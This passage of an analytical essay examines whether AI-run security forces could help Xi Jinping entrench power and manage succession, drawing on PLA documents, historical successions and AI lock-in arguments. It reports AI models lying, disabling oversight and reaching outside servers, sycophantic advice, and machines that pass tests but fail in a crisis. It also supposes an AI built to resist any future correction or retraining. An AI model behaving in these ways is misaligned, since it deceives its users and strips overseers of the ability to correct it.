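Other evidence suggests that China's leaders want AI partly because they distrust those officers. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for technology used in command, intelligence, targeting and related work. They think the leadership does not trust its own chain of command and wants AI to anticipate an enemy's movements and make up for the army's lack of combat experience, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. This is mostly distrust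 of the officers' competence, and a system that helps an inexperienced general plan a battle does not stop him from joining a coup.

Lim found almost no support in *PLA Daily* for replacing commanders' judgement with AI. Chinese military writers are also more cautious about present technology than about the future. According to NDU Press (2025), some expect AI decision-making to develop in phases. In the first phase it would improve human decisions, for example by letting a commander ask a language model about similar past wars.

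The army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, has also warned that AI models may tell commanders what they want to hear, endorsing their errors and ignoring alternatives to choices they have already made, according to Liu in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. The same fault would be dangerous in software that advised Xi on loyalty. If he suspected an innocent general, the software could supply reasons to support his suspicion, and he might dismiss someone who would have defended him.

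False reports from below could cause further mistakes. At the end of 2025, the CMC issued disciplinary rules against "fabricated training results" and false claims of readiness for war. Lim argues that officers who fear a purge will inflate their reports, and that AI trained on those reports will learn the falsehoods. About 340 articles in his collection discuss AI alongside data quality or training data, but he found none that connected bad data to the purges. Censors might forbid publishing this connection even if many officers see it.

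Lim adds that systems relying mainly on sensors, such as those that track submarines, are much less exposed to this problem. Similarly, an automated guard could reliably detect a column of trucks moving towards Zhongnanhai with its cameras, but it would need human reports to judge whether the officer leading the column was loyal.

### Whether the machines would obey anyone

The comparison so far has assumed that the machines obey their authorised commander. Weber lists "rogue AI" as a new vulnerability for the party. He wrote in October 2025 that some language models already lied, disabled their oversight mechanisms or got onto outside servers, and that the tendency might increase as AI became more powerful. He also asks what would happen if the system running a whole city or province, rather than a single robot, began to ignore its overseers.

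Scott Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, makes the more general objection in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term. Such states control people partly through fear of punishment, but nobody can imprison software or frighten it into confessing. They also rely on honour, sacrifice and loyalty to the party. AI can only imitate these, and Veitch writes that machine loyalty would "in human terms, be no loyalty at all".

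This is true, but it proves less than Veitch suggests, because Xi does not need a robot to feel loyal if it reliably follows his orders. He threatens and rewards officers because he cannot directly change their motives, whereas engineers can retrain a machine or switch it off.

However, an officer who fears punishment will usually still fear it in situations nobody planned for. Engineers can train and test a machine only in situations they can imagine or simulate, and a coup would be rare, confusing and full of deliberate deception. If the machine misunderstood its orders during one, Xi could not threaten or persuade it into doing better. Veitch's argument is strongest here, although he offers no tests of how often AI systems fail this way.

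Weber's examples are better evidence that AI systems can disobey, but they concern language models in general. His disobedient patrol robot is hypothetical, and neither he nor Veitch identifies a Chinese police or military machine that turned against its commander. An obviously disobedient machine might be withdrawn before it became dangerous. Forethought similarly argues that plotters would be less likely to use AI that was visibly pursuing its own aims. The greater danger for Xi is therefore a machine that passes its tests and then fails in a crisis.

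How much such failures matter depends on whether the machines fail separately or together. Suppose 1,000 robots guard Xi, and each has a 0.1% chance of misunderstanding an order. If they fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fail, but the others would almost certainly be enough to protect him. If they all run the same software and fail for the same reason, there is a 99.9% chance that none will fail and a 0.1% chance that all will. In that case, the guard would pass nearly every test but could still leave Xi with no protection.

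The three command arrangements offer different protection against machines that act without an order. Sole command offers very little, because nobody else has the authority to stop the machines if Xi does not notice the problem or cannot reach them. Requiring approval from several officials prevents some bad orders, but it does not help when no order was given. Rival forces provide a backup if their software is different, but two automated forces might also mistake each other for attackers and start fighting before their commanders understood why.

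Xi could also keep human guards, and would probably be wise to while he had doubts about the machines. But those guards would need to be strong enough to overcome a malfunctioning automated force, which would bring back the guardianship dilemma.

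## Leadership succession under an automated security system

Even a perfectly obedient security force could keep Xi Jinping in power only while he was alive and able to give orders. His control of the army depends on his standing with other officials and on their fear of him, and he can't leave either to an heir. Mao dominated China until he died in September 1976, yet within a month his widow was under arrest. Unlike Mao, Xi could leave behind automated forces that would go on guarding buildings and detaining people after his death. The contest to succeed him could then depend partly on whose orders those forces accepted.

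### The 2027 congress

The party will hold its 21st congress in the second half of 2027, when Xi will be 74. Observers widely expect him to secure a fourth term, according to Loo (2026) in *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*. The party began choosing 2,360 delegates in November 2026, according to HeadTopics' *시진핑, 2027년 당대회서 4연임 유력…중국 권력 구조 변화*, and party rules bar anyone vetters consider politically unfit, whatever their other merits. The legislature will decide in 2028 whether Xi also stays on as president.

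The lack of a named heir makes a fourth term for Xi more likely but does not guarantee it, the China specialist Xulio Ríos said in EFE's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín* (2026). He suggested watching Ding Xuexiang, a 64-year-old vice-premier, but saw no conclusive sign that Xi had chosen him. Ding is the youngest of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, and even he will be 70 in 2032, according to The Diplomat's *China's Political Calendar as a Guide to Leadership Succession* (2025).

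Deng Yuwen also thinks an heir is unlikely to emerge before the congress, according to Fakti's *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for*. He notes that officials born in the 1970s are starting to take over provincial governments. One of them, Zhu Junmin, became acting mayor of Shanghai in September 2026. But Xi and Hu Jintao each spent most of a decade in increasingly senior posts before becoming China's leader, so a successor from this generation might not be ready until well into the 2030s.

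Xi will be 79 at the 2032 congress and 82 in 2035, his target year for achieving "socialist modernisation". By then, his health may be a greater threat to his rule than his colleagues are. Suppose he faces a 4% chance each year of death or incapacity and a 2% chance of removal by insiders. His chance of losing power over a five-year term is then about 26%. If AI halved the danger from insiders, the total would fall only to about 22%.

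### The heir problem

In a 1952 article on succession in dictatorships, the political scientist John Herz described what scholars now call the crown prince problem. An heir reassures the elite, who would otherwise fear losing everything when the ruler died, but also gives them somebody else to follow. The economist Gordon Tullock developed the point in *Autocracy* (1987). A designated heir gains from the ruler's early death, and officials who want to keep their posts have reason to be on good terms with him. If the ruler names nobody, several ambitious people must prepare for a contest, and one of them may start it early.

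A simple example shows why an heir has more reason to attempt a coup when the ruler has longer to live. Becoming leader is worth 100 to the heir, losing his place is worth 0, and a failed coup is worth −50. Each year, there is a 10% chance that the ruler turns against him. If the ruler has ten years to live, the heir has a 35% chance of keeping his place that long, so waiting is worth 35. A coup with a 60% chance of success is worth 60 − 20 = 40, so he does better to attempt one. If the ruler has only three years to live, waiting is worth 73, so he does better to wait.

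A ruler should therefore name his heir late, although he can't know when his rule will end. Research cited by CSIS and the Lowy Institute found that fewer than half of China's emperors designated a successor, and that most who did waited until the final years of their reigns. Communist leaders who chose early often regretted it. Mao turned on his presumed successor, Liu Shaoqi, who died in captivity in 1969. His next heir apparent, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country.

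Rulers elsewhere have had similar trouble. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) describes how Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the presidency of Kazakhstan to a chosen successor in 2019 but kept control of the security council. During mass protests in January 2022, the successor forced him out of that role and arrested his allies. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe after he appeared to be preparing the way for his wife to succeed him.

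Retirement is also dangerous. CSIS and the Lowy Institute cite a finding that 41% of autocrats suffer exile, imprisonment or death within a year of leaving office, compared with 7% of democratic leaders. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao retired safely, but Xi has punished far more powerful people than either of them did. He would need a successor able and willing to protect him, and a leader with the power to install one could probably stay in office instead.

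Surveillance could make an heir less dangerous by letting Xi watch whom he met. Automated forces would make choosing an heir harder. The heir might be unable to enforce his authority after the succession without access to these forces, but giving him access earlier would put an army under his command while Xi still ruled.

In 1723 the Yongzheng emperor partially solved the succession problem by sealing his heir's name in a box behind a plaque in the palace, which officials opened after he died in 1735. Xi could in theory do the same with software, by storing an encrypted name and programming the machines to obey that person once they received proof of his death. Nobody could rally to an unknown heir, and the heir, unaware he had been chosen, would have no reason to hasten the succession. But an engineer might read or replace the name, and the officials who certified the death would decide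 when the transfer took place. Yongzheng was also choosing among his sons, whose right to rule the court already accepted, whereas an obscure provincial governor might control the machines but have very little other support.

### What usually happens when an autocrat dies

Autocrats' natural deaths in office have been much less disruptive than the heir problem might suggest. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* reports the results of Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's study of all 79 autocrats who died this way between 1946 and 2012.

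| Outcome | After a natural death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the leader left | 6% | 32% |

Their explanation is that a leader who dies in office leaves behind an elite that had chosen to support him. Its members risk losing their privileges if they fight one another, so they tend to unite behind a new leader. Leaders who leave in other ways often do so because the elite or the public has already turned against them. The comparison therefore partly measures how healthy the regimes were before their leaders left.

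When the leader died, 22% of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed, compared with 6% of those with stronger institutions. About ten of the 79 regimes had fallen by the following year, so this difference is based on few cases. China doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the party has written rules for choosing a leader but Xi has taken many of the party's powers for himself.

The 2022 study focuses on autocrats since the Cold War who had ruled for at least 20 years, a point Xi will reach in late 2032. Death was the most common way they left office, accounting for 31% of cases and half the exits of personalist leaders aged 65 or over. Coups removed only 10% of the long-serving leaders, which supports the view that rulers become safer from their colleagues over time. But Kendall-Taylor and Frantz warn that a leader who removes every alternative to himself leaves a "fraught and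 precarious context" for the transfer of power. Xi has removed alternatives to himself much as Putin has.

A leader's violent death may change a regime, even though a natural death in old age usually does not. Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, compared successful and failed assassination attempts on world leaders between 1875 and 2004, reasoning that luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. They found that assassinations of autocrats led, on average, to sustained moves towards democracy.

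These figures don't measure who wins the succession or how. A regime survival rate of 87% is encouraging for the party but much less so for individual leaders, who can lose power even when the regime survives. The Soviet regime survived Stalin's death and the Chinese party survived Mao's, but Beria and the Gang of Four lost the struggles that followed.

### How two forecasts for China have fared

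Richard McGregor and Jude Blanchette set out four scenarios for how Xi's rule might end in their 2021 study for CSIS and the Lowy Institute. Xi might hand over power at the 2022 congress, prepare a successor and retire in 2027 or 2032, face a challenge or coup, or suddenly die or become incapacitated. He did not hand over power in 2022, and a retirement in 2027 now looks improbable. McGregor and Blanchette thought any successor for 2027 would almost certainly have to join the Standing Committee in 2022 while under 63. Ding Xuexiang was the only new member young enough, which may be why people still mention him as a possible successor.

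*Terminal Authority* (Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), an assessment for the American research institute Jamestown, identifies five centres of power that a Chinese leader must control.

| Power centre | Nickname | Their assessment in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The PLA | The gun | Xi dominant, but his network disrupted by purges |
| Police and intelligence services | The knife | Possibly weaker control, since he reformed them late |
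| Central party bureaucracy | The paper | Run by people closely tied to Xi |
| Propaganda system | The pen | One of his strongest areas |
| Families of the revolutionary elite | The blood | Discontented, by rumour, but with little leverage |

In their three scenarios, Xi remains dominant, keeps his authority but faces growing challenges, or is sidelined or removed. They thought the first best described China at the time and the third was the least likely.

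Events in 2026 have made several of their observations about the army out of date. They described Xi as heavily reliant on Zhang Youxia, who was rumoured to be his most plausible challenger. Xi has since purged Zhang and cut the CMC from the four members they described to two. In their second scenario, purges become riskier as factions fight for survival, but Zhang's removal met no visible resistance. So far, the events of 2026 favour their first scenario over their second.

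In 2021, McGregor and Blanchette described the top of Xi's government as strikingly stable, but the recent purges have made that out of date. Their view that a coup was very unlikely without a systemic crisis still holds, as does the warning by Ajirotutu and colleagues that officials who now feign loyalty might gather around an heir once Xi named one. Ajirotutu and colleagues also point out that retired leaders no longer have a formal body like the Central Advisory Commission of Deng's era. If Xi died tomorrow, there might be nobody with the standing that party elders had in the 1980s to settle who led the party.

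### The first hours after a sudden death

Outsiders do not know how China's security systems would respond to Xi's death. Any account of the hours after his death relies on inference from published rules and past successions, and should not count as evidence of what would happen.

If Xi's three posts became vacant, the formal rules would quickly separate them. Under the state constitution, Han Zheng, the vice-president since 2023, would become president. He could not become general secretary, because party rules require the general secretary to come from the Politburo Standing Committee, which he left in 2022. The Central Committee would have to elect the general secretary and decide who chaired the Central Military Commission. Until it met, China would have a president with little power and nobody clearly entitled to command the army.

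Zhang Shengmin would be the only surviving member of the CMC. He could claim to be in charge for the time being, but a vice-chairman does not automatically become chairman. The party's rules also give the general secretary the job of convening the Politburo, which convenes the Central Committee. The general secretary's colleagues would no doubt find a way to meet without him, but they might disagree about who should call the meeting and where to hold it.

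If the chairman's post fell vacant, a security system built to obey him would need a new commander before the party could choose one. If the designers had named a deputy to take over, that deputy would start with a large advantage in the succession. If they had not, the decision might fall to whoever maintained the list of authorised users. A technician could add a new commander in minutes, before the Central Committee could assemble in Beijing.

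The people nearest the leader when he died would also have the advantage of knowing first. They could delay the announcement and keep issuing orders with his credentials. According to the ancient historian Sima Qian, the second Qin emperor came to the throne this way in 210 BC. In his account, the first emperor died on a journey, and his chief minister and a court eunuch hid the death and forged an edict ordering his eldest son to kill himself, which the son did. Another early text says the emperor had approved the younger son who succeeded him, so the story may be false. But forging an order is easier when the recipient trusts the seal on it, and an automated system might have only the credentials to show who was giving the order.

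The first faction to gain access to the system could probably win if it controlled the forces around Zhongnanhai and everyone else expected the Central Committee to accept the result. It could detain its main rivals, let its supporters' aircraft land and keep other aircraft grounded. The Central Committee's vote would then confirm what had already happened, much as the Politburo's did in 1976. The faction would be far less secure if the police or a nearby army command had separate systems, or if it controlled only machines that needed human crews. Two groups with partial access might each believe they were winning.

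Automation could also weaken the reason elites usually cooperate after a leader dies. Suppose a senior official values a safe place in a shared leadership at 70, sole control at 100 and arrest at 0. If he tries to seize control first, he has a 30% chance of success and is arrested if he fails, so the attempt is worth 30. If he waits and a rival moves first, he is also arrested. He should therefore strike only if he thinks the chance of a rival doing so is more than about 57%. If automated forces raise his own chance of success to 60%, he still prefers a safe share of power to an attempt at sole control, but he should strike if he thinks the chance of a rival moving first is more than about 14%.

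The designers could reduce this danger by making the machines reject new orders until the Central Committee had elected a chairman. That would remove the advantage of moving first, provided nobody could fake the vote. In the meantime, human soldiers would decide any fighting, as they would today. Xi's colleagues would have good reason to want such a rule, but Xi would have less, because a system that could switch to a new chairman after his death might also do so while he was alive.

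### A leader who might recover

A leader's incapacity could be more dangerous than his death. The vice-president can exercise powers that the president entrusts to him, but an unconscious president cannot entrust them. CSIS and the Lowy Institute found no public procedure for replacing an incapacitated general secretary or CMC chairman. They expected a long illness to slowly weaken the existing order and leave vulnerable the officials who owed their positions to Xi.

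If Xi fell seriously ill, everyone would also have to consider that he might recover. Anyone who had taken command of his forces during the illness might then face a charge of treason. Stalin lay dying for several days after his stroke in March 1953. Khrushchev later recalled that Beria cursed Stalin as he got worse, but knelt and kissed his hand when he seemed to improve.

Automated forces could prolong this uncertainty. If they recognised Xi by his face or fingerprint, his staff might be able to use either to issue orders while he was unconscious, and distant commanders could not easily tell whether the orders came from him. A doctor's certificate of incapacity could trigger a transfer of command, but this would make the doctor a target for every faction. Requiring Xi to confirm his identity regularly would avoid relying on doctors, but plotters could then trigger the transfer by keeping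 him away from the device used for the check.

A ruler might decline so slowly that no one could say when he became unfit. Leonid Brezhnev's health failed over several years while he led the Soviet Union, and Mao was seriously ill long before he died. Such a ruler might misunderstand a warning or sign whatever an aide put in front of him. Human officers can quietly ignore an order that makes no sense, but machines that followed it exactly would give more power to the aides who controlled what he saw.

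### Whether a ruler's aims could outlive him

The most ambitious version of the entrenchment claim is that technology could solve the succession problem. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was the main weakness of totalitarian regimes. The successors of both Stalin and Mao abandoned much of their predecessors' programmes. Caplan thought that future rulers might avoid this by extending their lives or by screening people for personality traits that made them likely to dissent. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, but admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork.

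*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the stronger claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them for millions of years or more. AGI means AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can. Human institutions change because their members die and their successors think differently. Digital systems could make exact copies of themselves, correct errors in the copies and consult an old version whenever a new one seemed to have drifted from the original aims.

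This requires much more than robots that follow orders. Engineers would have to give AI systems a chosen set of goals and confirm that the systems had adopted them. The systems would need to run the economy and the army, maintain their own hardware and defeat anyone who tried to change them. They would also need enough power to deal with outside threats, so the argument is most convincing for an institution that dominates the world. A Chinese system would face the United States and other countries with advanced AI of their own. It might have to change its aims to keep up with them, or it might lose a war.

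Another difficulty is deciding what a dead leader would have wanted. In 1977 Hua Guofeng tried to tie the party to Mao's wishes with a policy of upholding all of Mao's decisions and instructions. Deng replied with one of Mao's own slogans, "seek truth from facts", to justify abandoning much of what Mao had done. An AI system might apply Xi's writings more consistently than Hua could apply Mao's. But the writings don't cover every future war or economic crisis, so the system would have to choose between interpretations that Xi never compared.

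After Xi's death, a new general secretary would have little reason to obey the security system Xi left behind if he could retrain it. To prevent retraining, Xi would have to build a system that no future leader could correct, and give it control of enough force to defend itself. While he lived, he would have to trust it not to turn against him. A leader who won't trust a human heir might find that hard to accept, though he could delay the final transfer of power until he was dying.

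A weaker form of lock-in is more plausible with present technology. The October 2026 plenum praised "Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building", according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). This adds to the doctrine that officials must already study. The party could train language models on that doctrine and use them to vet candidates for promotion. After 20 years, the software might have approved most senior officials. A successor could still replace the software, but he and the colleagues whose support he needed would have risen through the same selection.
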